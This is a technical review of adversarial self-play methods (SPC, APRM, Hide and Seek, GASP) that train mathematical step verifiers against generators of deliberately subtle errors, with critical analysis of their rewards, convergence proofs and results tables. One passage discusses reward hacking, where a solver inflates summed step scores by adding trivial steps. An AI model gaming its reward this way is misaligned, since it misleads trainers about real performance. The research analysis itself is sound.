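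Even a clear lead over the process reward model would be hard to interpret, because SPC checked steps as the solver wrote them and the process reward model scored finished solutions. The comparison therefore changes both the judge and how it is used. Xiong and colleagues separately tested different judges in one search procedure, which also allowed up to five attempts per step. A 7B solver scored 73.3% on MATH500 without a judge, between 74.8% and 76.9% with judges that gave only a verdict, and between 77.5% and 79.0% with judges that reasoned first. These results support written critiques over verdicts alone, though the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

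Chen and colleagues do not report any search with the initial critic, so we do not know how much of the improvement in solving problems comes from the adversarial game. Part of it, perhaps most, might come from the imitation training on human step labels.

### Results on AIME 2024

The second test consists of the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

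| Percentage solved, AIME 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver alone | 4.3 | 14.4 | 53.8 |
| SPC alone | 5.6 | 17.7 | 52.6 |
| PRM alone | 3.3 | 16.7 | 63.3 |
| Voting alone | 3.3 | 16.7 | 70.0 |
| Voting and PRM | 3.3 | 16.7 | 73.3 |
| Voting and SPC | 6.7 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

With only 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues highlight the 23.3% that Qwen reached with voting and SPC, against 16.7% for voting with the process reward model, but the difference is seven problems solved instead of five. The standard error for the 23.3% score is nearly eight points. The results without voting are somewhat steadier because they were averaged over at least three runs, but they still cover the same 30 problems.

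For the distilled R1 model, SPC alone slightly lowered the score, from 53.8% to 52.6%. The drop is well within the noise, but the lack of any gain is more informative because voting alone added 16 points. Xiong and colleagues note that cutting at blank lines splits the output of most open reasoning models into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. If SPC's critic rejects 32% of correct steps, as it did on DeltaBench, it would wrongly reject about 48 steps in a solution of 150 correct ones. Reasoning models also try ideas that fail and then abandon them, and a critic that interrupts every failed idea may get in the way. It is less clear why the same search helped this model on MATH500, though possibly it did so because the problems are easier and their solutions shorter.

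### Was the computing cost matched?

A solution written under SPC's supervision takes more computation than an unsupervised one, because the solver writes some steps several times and the critic critiques each attempt. Chen and colleagues gave every voting method five solutions and present this as a fair comparison, but they publish no counts of tokens or computation.

Xiong and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes about ten steps of 74 tokens per problem. If each step takes 1.4 attempts, as in the formula, and each critique takes 200 tokens, one guided search uses roughly 1,050 tokens from the solver and 2,800 from the critic, about as much compute as five plain solutions. With a 32B solver, the critic accounts for a smaller share of the compute, and the total is a little over two plain solutions. The assumed number of retries, at least, is realistic, because in Xiong and colleagues'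 search with the best judge, the 7B solver discarded 295 tokens for every 653 it kept, or 45% extra.

By this estimate, SPC alone and voting alone use about the same amount of compute with the Llama solver and score about the same. With the 32B solver, SPC may use less compute than voting. Five guided searches with Llama would use as much compute as about 26 plain solutions, so the fair comparison for the 62.8% from SPC and voting combined is a vote among 26 solutions. Chen and colleagues tested a vote among five.

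Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made a matched comparison with voting, although their verifier checked whole solutions. The verifier often wrote several critiques of a solution, each about twice as long as the solution itself, and its verdicts decided which solution to submit. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, verification needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8 points. On AIME 2024 it nearly doubled voting's best score, but used 256 times as much computation. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so a verifier is mainly useful once more votes no longer help. These multiples depend on the verifier, since training it reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to 16 compared with only prompting it.

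Checking steps could take less compute than this, since the solver doesn't have to finish a solution that has already gone wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues ran the closest test of this idea, using a 1.5B solver specialised in mathematics and verifiers based on a 7B process reward model.

| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Estimated computation per MATH problem (trillion operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
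| Voting, 5 solutions | 75.2 | 35.4 | 9 |
| Voting, 25 solutions | 76.5 | 38.7 | 45 |
| Voting weighted by scores, 25 solutions | 80.5 | 43.6 | 253 |
| Guided search, 5 searches and a vote | 81.1 | 45.0 | 290 |

The guided search beat a plain vote among 25 solutions by 4.6 points on MATH500, using about as many solver tokens but over six times the computation. It beat weighted voting, which uses a verifier only on finished solutions, by 0.6 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. Most of the benefit on these two tests therefore came from having a verifier at all, and consulting it while the solver was writing added little. The gap was larger on the science, commonsense and logic questions the team also tried. For SPC, the table suggests that 20 more votes would have closed some, but perhaps not all, of the gap on MATH500.

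Guided search may also lose its advantage as the sampling budget grows. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a process reward model started more than 20% ahead of plain repeated sampling. With 32 samples it was about 5% behind, and it fell further behind on harder problems, probably because guided search keeps returning to partial solutions that the verifier overrates. SPC should be less vulnerable to this because its searches run independently and take the first acceptable step, but Chen and colleagues tried no more than five searches.

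*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, found no clear advantage for checking steps. Its pipeline uses open models to restate an answer as a chain of small steps and judge each one, then either certifies the answer or declines. On 100 graduate-level science questions, it certified an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. Voting was right 82.9% of the time when it used the same number of output tokens and answered equally often. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 percentage points.

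The solvers in SPC's experiments date from 2024 and January 2025, and both they and the tests are now outdated. Gupta and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, solved 96.7% of the first 100 MATH500 problems without help. That leaves almost nothing for a critic to correct, and their step checker raised accuracy by only 1.8 points while declining to answer 13% of the time. A useful test of SPC's search today would need harder problems and a current solver. If Zhou and colleagues are right, that solver's errors would also be harder for a 7B critic to find.

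## A variant in which the judge gives a score

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja et al., November 2025) uses the same game, but the judge outputs a probability that a step is correct instead of writing a critique. The system, Adversarially Trained Process Reward Models (APRM), trains a sneaky generator against this judge, which is a process reward model. Both players start from Llama-3.1-8B.

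The two players take turns training, each for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen. They switch hundreds of times over 5,000 training steps, so the generator, unlike SPC's, always faces a recent version of the judge. APRM's learning rule, unlike SPC's, also removes any benefit from pushing the importance ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Half of the judge's training data consists of correct steps from the worked solutions in the MATH dataset. The other half consists of errors produced by the current generator and its past versions.

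APRM needs no human step labels, even at the start, but it does need complete solutions written by people. The correct steps are human text and the wrong ones are partly a language model's text, so the judge could earn some of its reward by recognising the model's style instead of finding errors. Limits on how far a rewrite may depart from the original reduce this risk. Showing the judge correct steps that a model had reworded would be a good check.

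### A rule-based test of wrongness

In APRM, a program compares the rewritten step with the original, rather than a solver finishing the solution from the rewritten step. The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes this as a fast set of automatic mathematical checks that replaces a person or a large AI judge.

The program first checks that the two versions are close but not identical. The rewrite must be between half and twice as long as the original. The edit distance between them, the share of the text that must change to turn one into the other, can be at most 0.35. A small language model turns each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of the two lists must be between 0.5 and 0.9. The upper limit may exclude some of the subtlest errors, because two long sentences that differ in a single digit often have a similarity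 above 0.9.

The program then checks for faults. The table shows these checks applied to the earlier example in which the generator counts the divisors of 72 as 3 × 2 = 6 instead of (3 + 1)(2 + 1) = 12.

| Check | Fault | Present in the divisors example? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic | The two formulas don't simplify to the same expression | Yes |
| Numeric | The two values differ by more than 0.000001 | Yes |
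| Algebraic | The step uses an illegal operation, such as dividing by zero | No |
| Theorem conditions | The step uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold | No |
| Units | The units are inconsistent | No |
| Variables | A symbol changes its role | No |

A further check requires the numbers, names and operators in the two versions to overlap substantially but not completely.

The published rule for combining these results can't be the one the team used. Each check gives 1 if it finds its fault and 0 if it doesn't, and the rule multiplies the results. A step counts as wrong only if the product is 1, so it would have to contain every fault in the table at once. Almost no real mistake would qualify, including the divisors example. The rule also doesn't cover cases where the symbolic and numeric checks abstain because a step contains no formula they can evaluate. Presumably one fault is enough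 in practice. The paper gives the project page as the address of its code, but the page has a summary of the method and no code, so the actual rule remains unknown.

If one fault is enough, this test can detect errors that SPC's completion test misses. The symbolic check would catch the false factorisation in the quadratic example, because (x − 1)(x − 5) and (x − 2)(x − 4) differ by 3. It also takes much less compute than a dozen or more completions.

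The rule-based test's weakness is that a step can differ from the original without being wrong. For example, the true statement that 72 has 10 divisors apart from 1 and 72 gives 10 where the original gives 12, so the numeric check would mark it as wrong. The completion test makes this mistake only when the statement misleads the solver, whereas the rule-based test could make it whenever a rewrite correctly calculates a different quantity. The rule-based test also has little to compare when the error is in the words rather than the numbers, as in a false claim that two cases cover all possibilities. Juneja and colleagues chose the thresholds by validation and found the results robust to small changes in them, but that doesn't measure how often the labels are right, which people would have to find out by checking a sample of the steps.

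### No penalty for being caught

The generator earns +1 if its step is wrong and the judge accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the judge catches it, and −1 if the step isn't wrong. The judge earns +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. The important difference from SPC is that the generator gets 0 when it is caught, where Chen and colleagues give it −1.

Let v be the share of rewrites that are really wrong, and m the share of those that the judge misses. The generator's average reward is

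APRM: vm − (1 − v) = v(1 + m) − 1

SPC: vm − v(1 − m) − (1 − v) = 2vm − 1.

In SPC the generator's expected reward depends only on the product vm. If the critic catches every error, m is 0 and the generator receives −1 whatever it writes. In APRM its expected reward would then be v − 1, so it could still learn to write wrong steps. This is useful early in training, when many rewrites are harmless. At the rates of SPC's first generator (v = 0.215 and m = 0.206), raising v by one percentage point would increase the expected reward under APRM almost six times as much as raising m by one point. Under SPC's rewards, the two increases have about the same effect.

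The drawback is that glaring errors become a safe choice for the generator. In APRM, a rewrite that is certain to be wrong and certain to be caught earns 0. Suppose a subtler kind of rewrite is wrong 60% of the time, and the judge misses half of the wrong ones. It earns 0.6 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.1 on average, so the APRM generator does better with the glaring error. In SPC the glaring error earns −1 and the subtle rewrite averages −0.4, so the generator does better with the subtle one. APRM's generator should therefore turn to subtle errors only once it can write them reliably.

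### Does the game settle down?

Juneja and colleagues argue that APRM's game has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own, and that training converges to it. To each player's average reward they add two terms:

average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + c · H(π),

where π₀ is the player's starting policy and H is the entropy, which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its probability over different outputs. Both τ and c are 0.01.

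Standard theorems in game theory guarantee that this variant has an equilibrium. They apply because outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and because the added terms make each player's objective strictly concave in its own output probabilities when the other player is held fixed. The strict concavity also means that each player has exactly one best reply.

The argument for convergence has a gap. It relies on optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), an update rule that uses the previous gradient as well as the current one to dampen the cycles that two competing learners can fall into. If z contains both players' policies, η is the learning rate and F(z) contains the gradients with their signs reversed, the rule is

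new z = z − η · (2F(z) − F(previous z)).

OGDA does converge quickly if the game is strongly monotone, which means that for some positive μ and any two points z and z′,

(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ μ‖z − z′‖².

Roughly, the two players' updates together always pull toward the equilibrium. The team derives this property from the concavity of each player's objective, but concavity only describes what happens when one player moves and the other stays fixed. It doesn't limit how strongly one player's move changes the other's incentives.

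A game in which each player picks a single number makes the problem visible. One player picks x, the other picks y, and their payoffs are

u₁ = −tx²/2 + axy

u₂ = −ty²/2 + bxy.

For any positive t, each payoff is concave in that player's own number, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. Here F = (tx − ay, ty − bx), and multiplying it by (x, y) gives

t(x² + y²) − (a + b)xy.

Since xy can be anywhere from −(x² + y²)/2 to (x² + y²)/2, the game is strongly monotone only if t > |a + b|/2. In a zero-sum game, b = −a, so any positive t is enough, but a general-sum game may need a larger t. For example, with a = b = 1 and t = 0.5, players who start at x = y = 0.1 move away from the equilibrium, although both payoffs are concave. Even with OGDA, their distance from it grows by about 5% per update at a learning rate of 0.1.

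APRM's payoffs fit this pattern. Let x be the probability that the generator writes a particular wrong step and y the probability that the judge accepts it. The generator's payoff from that step is xy and the judge's is x(1 − 2y). This gives a = 1 and b = −2, so strong monotonicity requires t > 0.5. For a choice between two equally likely options, the added terms give only t = 0.08.

This gap in the proof doesn't imply that APRM fails to converge. Because a and b have opposite signs here, the players still spiral inward if their updates are small enough. The theorem also assumes that both players update at once using exact gradients, while APRM alternates between them and estimates gradients from batches of four examples. Training changes a neural network's weights, and an objective that is concave in the output probabilities is generally not concave in those weights. Juneja and colleagues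 acknowledge that large-scale training dynamics and algorithms for more stable training need further study.

"Sneaky-step generators and step critics" also proves that the generator can't collapse onto a few kinds of error, because every possible output keeps some probability at the equilibrium. With the published settings, this guarantee has almost no practical effect. If two outputs start out equally likely and one has an expected reward higher by 1, that output becomes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely as the other. In practice the generator would never write the less likely one, even though its probability stays above zero.

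### Removing OGDA and the entropy term

The practical evidence for these choices comes from training judges without them and using each judge to guide GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model.

| Percentage solved | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Without the entropy term | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Without OGDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
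| Without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |

JEEBench consists of problems from India's engineering entrance examination. In the table, OGDA adds 6.0 points overall and the entropy term adds 4.3, but the scores are suspiciously regular. Every score is 5% lower than the full version's without the entropy term, 7% lower without OGDA, and 8% lower without either, all to within about a tenth of a point. Separate measurements on three different tests would hardly ever show such uniform drops, because chance alone would move each score by a point or more. Until the paper explains this pattern, the table gives little support to either component.

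### How the generator's errors changed

Juneja and colleagues illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die whose faces show 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2. The correct step in the paper counts two odd and four even faces, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3.

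| Training step | Generator's version | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | There are three odd and three even faces, so each probability is 1/2 | Miscounts, although it lists the faces correctly |
| 1,000 | After an odd roll, all the numbers double, giving 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 | Misreads the problem, since only the odd numbers double |
| 3,000 | The chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, so the answer is their average, 1/4 | Gives the two cases equal weight |

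The last error is much harder to spot than the first. Every number in it is right except the result, and the generator writes out the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 but doesn't use them. Weighting the cases by these probabilities gives 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

A single chosen example can't establish a trend, and this one fits badly with the description of the test. The version from step 3,000 has about 380 characters and the printed original has about 210. That difference alone makes the edit distance at least 0.44, over the limit of 0.35. Either the generator was rewriting a different step than the one shown, or the program did not apply the limit as described. The comparison would also mean little, because the original step gives the chances of an odd or even roll and the rewrite gives the answer to the whole problem.

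### Search with the judge

Juneja and colleagues used the trained judge to guide four solvers on five tests, giving each method the same amount of computation. The main baseline is ReST-MCTS, an earlier system that gets its step labels from tree search instead of an adversary. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over it, but the preprint's full results table does not support that figure. Several of the table's averages don't match the five scores beside them.

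| Solver | ReST-MCTS, published average | ReST-MCTS, mean of its five scores | APRM, published average | APRM, mean of its five scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |

Using the simple means, APRM's average gain is 2.3 points. The published averages would give 4.6, so the stated 3.4 matches neither.

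The largest discrepancy affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Juneja and colleagues write that judges trained on fixed data can become less useful as solvers get larger. They base this on ReST-MCTS falling 7.6 points behind prompting methods with Gemma-3-27B, a comparison that uses the published 72.6. With the mean of 79.9, ReST-MCTS is 2.2 points ahead of Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the solver explores and rates its own partial solutions. APRM's advantage over Tree of Thoughts does grow with the size of the solver, from 3.1 points to 4.4. But with Gemma-3-27B, prompting a language model to act as judge averages 80.7, only 1.1 points below APRM.

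APRM's gain over ReST-MCTS also varies widely between tests. Averaged over the four solvers, APRM gains 5.2 points on OlympiadBench and 3.1 on JEEBench, but loses 0.9 on MATH500. The paper reports a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench and calls it the largest, which suggests a mix-up with OlympiadBench.

The columns for the two remaining tests appear to be swapped. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the AMC collection has 83, but the prompting methods' scores under "AIME25" are multiples of 1/83, such as 85.5% (71 of 83), and those under "AMC" are multiples of 1/30, such as 73.3% (22 of 30). With the headings switched, the gains over ReST-MCTS are 2.6 points on AMC and 1.6 on AIME. The switch doesn't affect the overall means, but it explains why Gemma-3-12B appears to score more than twice as high on AIME, the harder competition.

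For a single solver, the standard error of the mean over five tests is about 2 points, mostly because AIME has only 30 problems. Averaging over four solvers reduces this error somewhat, but less than four independent experiments would, because all four solve the same problems. A gain of 2.3 points is therefore encouraging but could still be mostly chance.

On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 64.0% with the judge, 62.3% with ReST-MCTS and 61.4% with Tree of Thoughts. Gemma-3-12B scored lower with the judge (43.2%) than with Tree of Thoughts (47.6%). In that comparison, APRM's score is between 3% and 4% above that of ReST-MCTS in each of the ten columns, a regularity much like the one in the experiment without OGDA.

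The team also tried Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B as generator and as judge. Using the 13B model for both instead of the 8B model raised solver accuracy by about 3.8 points, and changing the generator helped more than changing the judge. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a larger generator exposes the judge to a wider range of errors. However, Llama-2-13B is from an older family and is far weaker at mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. If the result holds, variety in the errors may matter more than the generator's mathematical skill.

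### The judge as a training reward

A process reward model can also help train a solver. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems by having it write 16 solutions to each and reinforcing those that earned more than the group's average reward. One version received a reward only for a correct final answer. Others also received the sum of a judge's probabilities over all the steps. The headings of the last two columns are swapped here.

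| Percentage solved | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AMC | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
| With the ReST-MCTS judge | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 61.4 | 23.3 |
| With the APRM judge | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 65.7 | 25.3 |

These are APRM's most impressive results. The 6.8-point gain over the answer-only reward on MATH500 is about four standard errors, and the 10.4-point gain on JEEBench is also well beyond sampling error. APRM also beats the ReST-MCTS judge on all five tests, though by less. SPC has no comparable experiment because its critic guided only the search for solutions.

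Adding up the step scores is a risky way to compute the reward. Three steps at 0.9 total 2.7 and ten total 9, so a solver can raise its reward by splitting its work into more steps or adding trivial ones. *Stop Summation* reports that training collapsed at the beginning when each step was credited with the sum of future scores. Crediting each step with the lowest future score instead gave results similar to those from training with checkable answers. Basing a tenth of the rewards on checkable answers reduced this kind of exploitation further and produced the best model.

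APRM includes a final-answer reward, which may be what stops the solver from gaming the judge, and its higher scores show no sign of a collapse. But among solutions that reach the right answer, the sum still favours longer ones. Comparing the number of steps before and after training would show whether the solver exploited this.

### What the judge catches and misses

Juneja and colleagues compare several judges with the human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. APRM's judge does best on accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall). However, they report these results only in a chart, and they used a different selection of steps from SPC's, so the results can't be used to rank APRM against SPC.

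One of their examples shows the kind of error that a rule-based test should help catch. A solver has to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. It cancels the factor x − 1, substitutes 1 and gets 5. Cancelling amounts to dividing by zero when x = 1, but the team counts 5 as correct, so checking whether completions reach the right answer would never expose the error. APRM's judge rejected the step, while the ReST-MCTS judge accepted it.

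The example meant to show that the judge also works in chemistry is less convincing. According to the paper, the judge detected that a solver had not converted centimetres to metres when calculating a pressure. But the printed step gives 26.9 pascals for a height of 0.28 centimetres, which is the right value after conversion. Either the paper prints a corrected version of the step, or the judge rejected a correct step.

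The judge often misses misapplied theorems. In one case, a solver was asked whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. The solver used the alternating series test, which requires the signs to alternate from one term to the next. Here the signs change only between increasingly long blocks of terms, but the judge accepted the step. The team's comment on this failure wrongly describes the sum as conditionally convergent. The block with ⌊√n⌋ = k has 2k + 1 terms, each between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k in absolute value, so it adds up to about 2 in absolute value. The running total therefore keeps changing by about 2 from block to block and never converges.

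In the other case, three positive numbers add up to 3, and the solver had to decide whether the sum of x/(1 + x²) over the three is at most 3/2. It applied Jensen's inequality, which here requires the function to be concave. The function is concave only up to √3, about 1.73, but one of the numbers can be almost 3. The conclusion is still true, because x/(1 + x²) is never more than 1/2, but the reasoning is invalid, and the judge again accepted it.

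Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator is too small to invent errors of this type, but the test may be an equally important cause. A misapplied theorem often leaves the formula and its value unchanged, so the symbolic and numeric checks miss it. Only the check on theorem conditions could confirm the error, and that would require a program to recognise the theorem in ordinary prose, know its conditions and decide whether they hold. The paper lists this check without explaining how it works. If it usually fails, the generator receives −1 for the errors that the judge most needs to practise on, and learns to stop writing them.

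## Variants that corrupt whole solutions or the solver's own reasoning

When a generator writes a whole solution, a program can check the final answer, so there is no need for a special test for errors like those in SPC and APRM. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a system called the Hide and Seek Game.

The same model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles under different prompts. As the sneaky generator, it is given a problem and writes a full solution containing a hidden error. As the diagnoser, it reads that solution and the reference answer, then writes a report on what went wrong. A separate model, which isn't trained, uses the report to correct the solution.

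Checking only the final answer is easy, but it misses false steps that lead to a right answer. It also marks a solution wrong if its reasoning is flawless but its final number differs from the reference answer.

### A reward inside a reward

Zou and colleagues build all their rewards from one formula, which combines a main goal with a secondary one:

R(main, secondary) = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary).

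If the main goal fails completely, the reward is at most 0.05. If it succeeds, the reward is at least 0.6, and the secondary goal determines how far above 0.6 it is.

Let c be 1 if the third model reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. For outputs with the right format and a suitable length, the two rewards are

diagnoser: D = R(verdict is right, c)

generator: R(answer is wrong, R(1 − D, 1 − c)).

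Suppose the generator's answer is wrong and the diagnoser recognises this, but the correction fails. The diagnoser earns D = 1 × (0.6 + 0) = 0.6. The generator's inner reward is R(0.4, 1) = 0.4, so it earns 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.76 in total. Rewards in the other cases are calculated the same way.

| Outcome | Generator | Diagnoser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer, diagnosed and corrected | 0.61 | 1 |
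| Wrong answer, diagnosed but not corrected | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer, neither diagnosed nor corrected | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Generator's answer is right | 0.03 to 0.05 | Depends on its verdict |

As in APRM, the generator can safely make a glaring error, because it earns 0.61 even when the diagnoser catches it. Zou and colleagues partly offset this by training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several outputs for the same input and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Once all eight solutions in a group are wrong, they differ mainly in how well the error is hidden. If four earn 0.61 and four earn 0.99, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1.

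The diagnoser then trains on whichever of the eight solutions gave the generator the highest reward. Because it has the reference answer, it can achieve its main goal, a correct verdict, by comparing the two final answers without finding the error. Most of its diagnoses should therefore have the right verdict, so training separates good diagnoses from bad ones by whether the correction succeeds.

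### What the corrections measure

Zou and colleagues tested the diagnoses on new errors from the trained generator, using math problems from GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath-TIR. Five models each tried to correct the errors twice, once with its own diagnosis and once with the trained model's. The table gives the average success rate across the three sets.

| Model making the correction | With its own diagnosis | With the trained diagnosis |
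| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 67.0% |

The gains are large, but all the errors came from the game's own generator. The diagnoser had trained on errors from that generator, while the other models had not. Zou and colleagues also chose the final version of the model whose generator produced errors that led to the fewest successful corrections. They report no test on natural errors.

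A second problem is that the diagnosis may give away the answer. The diagnoser has the reference answer, and including it in the report makes the correction easier, especially in training, where the correcting model sees the solution and the diagnosis but not the problem. The tests may have worked in a similar way. With its own diagnoses, GPT-4o corrected only 36.3% of the GSM8K solutions, although even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solves 85.3% of GSM8K problems from scratch. Zou and colleagues don't state whether the untrained models also had the reference answer when they wrote their diagnoses.

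With the trained diagnoses, the smallest model did about as well as GPT-4o, which fits the idea that success depends mostly on the diagnosis. But the diagnoses can't all state the answer, because success on MATH was only 52% to 57%. Zou and colleagues have released the errors and diagnoses, so anyone could count how many diagnoses contain the reference answer.

When GPT-4o compared pairs of diagnoses for the 94 NuminaMath-TIR errors, it usually called a tie. It preferred Qwen3-4B's diagnosis after training 22 times and the one before training 4 times, with 68 ties. For the other models' diagnoses, it called between 59 and 73 ties. The preference for the trained diagnoses is probably real, but it appears in a minority of cases. The ties are also consistent with the concern about leaked answers, because a report can be far more useful to the correcting model without explaining the error better.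 However, GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, so some ties may come from verdicts that changed with the order.

A diagnoser of this kind needs a reference answer, which isn't available during a solver's search, so even a perfect one couldn't guide that search as SPC's critic does.

### Did the game make the errors subtler?

The evidence is better for the generator. Zou and colleagues trained two other generators for comparison, one with no opponent and one rewarded for fooling a fixed reward model. The second setup imitates the prover-verifier game but doesn't retrain the verifier. The five models failed to correct 56.2% of the errors from the generator trained in the game, 38.5% of those from the generator trained against the fixed reward model, and 27.4% of those from the generator with no opponent.

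Zou and colleagues explain the ranking by two trivial kinds of error. In one, the reasoning is right and only the final answer has changed. In the other, the mistake is obvious from the solution itself, for example because it reaches the right result and then replaces it. They found neither kind in 92.6% of the game's solutions. With no opponent, nearly half of the solutions had one or both.

This explains only part of the ranking. The generator trained against the reward model revealed its mistake in 94.6% of its solutions, yet its errors were harder to correct than those of the generator with no opponent. Since all three generators write their solutions from scratch, some of the "hidden" errors could also be unintentional mistakes on hard problems.

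### Rewriting part of the solver's own solution

The Hide and Seek Game trains a model to explain errors in a finished solution. A solver also has to notice errors in its own unfinished work. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP), a method meant to train this ability.

GASP starts from a correct solution by the solver. A program cuts it off at the beginning or after a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. The same model, as the "polluter", rewrites the next 10% or so. The solver continues from the rewritten text without warning that it may contain an error. In the divisors problem, it might have to continue from the claim that 72 has 3 × 2 = 6 divisors.

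The solver earns 1 if it still reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the polluter earns 1 if the solver fails. To make sure failures come from the rewriting, Li and colleagues use only problems that the initial model solved in all four attempts.

This is a weaker test than SPC's completion test, because the polluter succeeds after a single failed continuation. The polluter is prompted to include at least one false mathematical statement, such as changing 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the statement is false, so a true but misleading sentence also earns 1 if the solver fails. That does less harm in GASP than in SPC, because GASP has no critic to learn to reject the sentence. The solver only learns to reach the right answer despite it.

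### Too few recoveries to learn from

At first, the solver usually accepts the rewritten text and fails. GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Even with the groups of 64 that Li and colleagues use, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of recovering, only about 6% of groups contain a success.

A single success still gives a poor training signal. With k successes in a group of G attempts, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9, while each failure's is about −0.13. The update therefore depends heavily on that one text, including features unrelated to the recovery. With more successes, such features tend to cancel out.

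The published figures leave some doubt about how severe this shortage was. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered on 14.7% of GSM8K problems. If it had that chance of recovering on every problem, almost every group of 64 would contain a success. Recoveries must therefore have been concentrated on a minority of problems, or been much rarer on the MATH problems used in training.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues give the solver the original and rewritten text side by side and ask it for a repair of one to four sentences that could follow the rewritten version. In the divisors problem, it might write, "But each exponent can also be 0, so there are 4 × 3 choices." They then train the solver to imitate this repair when it sees only the rewritten text. Finding an error is much easier with the correct version for comparison, so the solver can write repairs that it would seldom produce during a solution.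 Imitating them makes recoveries more common, and GRPO can then reinforce the ones that work. The weight on imitation is small (0.04 for Qwen3-8B) and falls to zero by the end of training.

GPT-5 could write the repairs instead, but this worked less well. Li and colleagues argue that a repair helps in proportion to how likely the solver already is to write it. To first order, they estimate the improvement as

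η · ω · π(w|s) · Q · ‖∇ log π(w|s)‖²,

where w is the repair, s is the problem with the rewritten text, Q is the chance of success after the repair, η is the learning rate and ω is the weight on the repair. The estimate favours self-written repairs if the last factor, the squared size of the gradient, is similar for both kinds. But the team also warns that unfamiliar repairs can cause larger gradients, which would offset some of the difference. The derivation also ignores how a repair changes the probability of other successful texts. That effect may not be small, since any exact wording of several sentences is very unlikely.

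A simpler reason is that imitating unfamiliar text changes the model more. After training on GPT-5's repairs, the model's internal representations shifted further, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, fell more.

### How much of the gain comes from the game

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Recovery is the share of GSM8K problems that the model solved despite a rewritten passage. GPT-5 wrote these passages, so the solver faced a different opponent than in training. On MR-GSM8K, the model has to find the first error in a given solution and explain it. "Solved problems" are those the model got right in all four attempts without interference.

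| Training | Recovery, solved problems | MR-GSM8K, solved problems | Recovery, all problems | MR-GSM8K, all problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7 | 18.2 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Game alone | 44.4 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 28.7 |
| Game with GPT-5's repairs | 66.9 | 40.7 | 46.4 | 38.7 |
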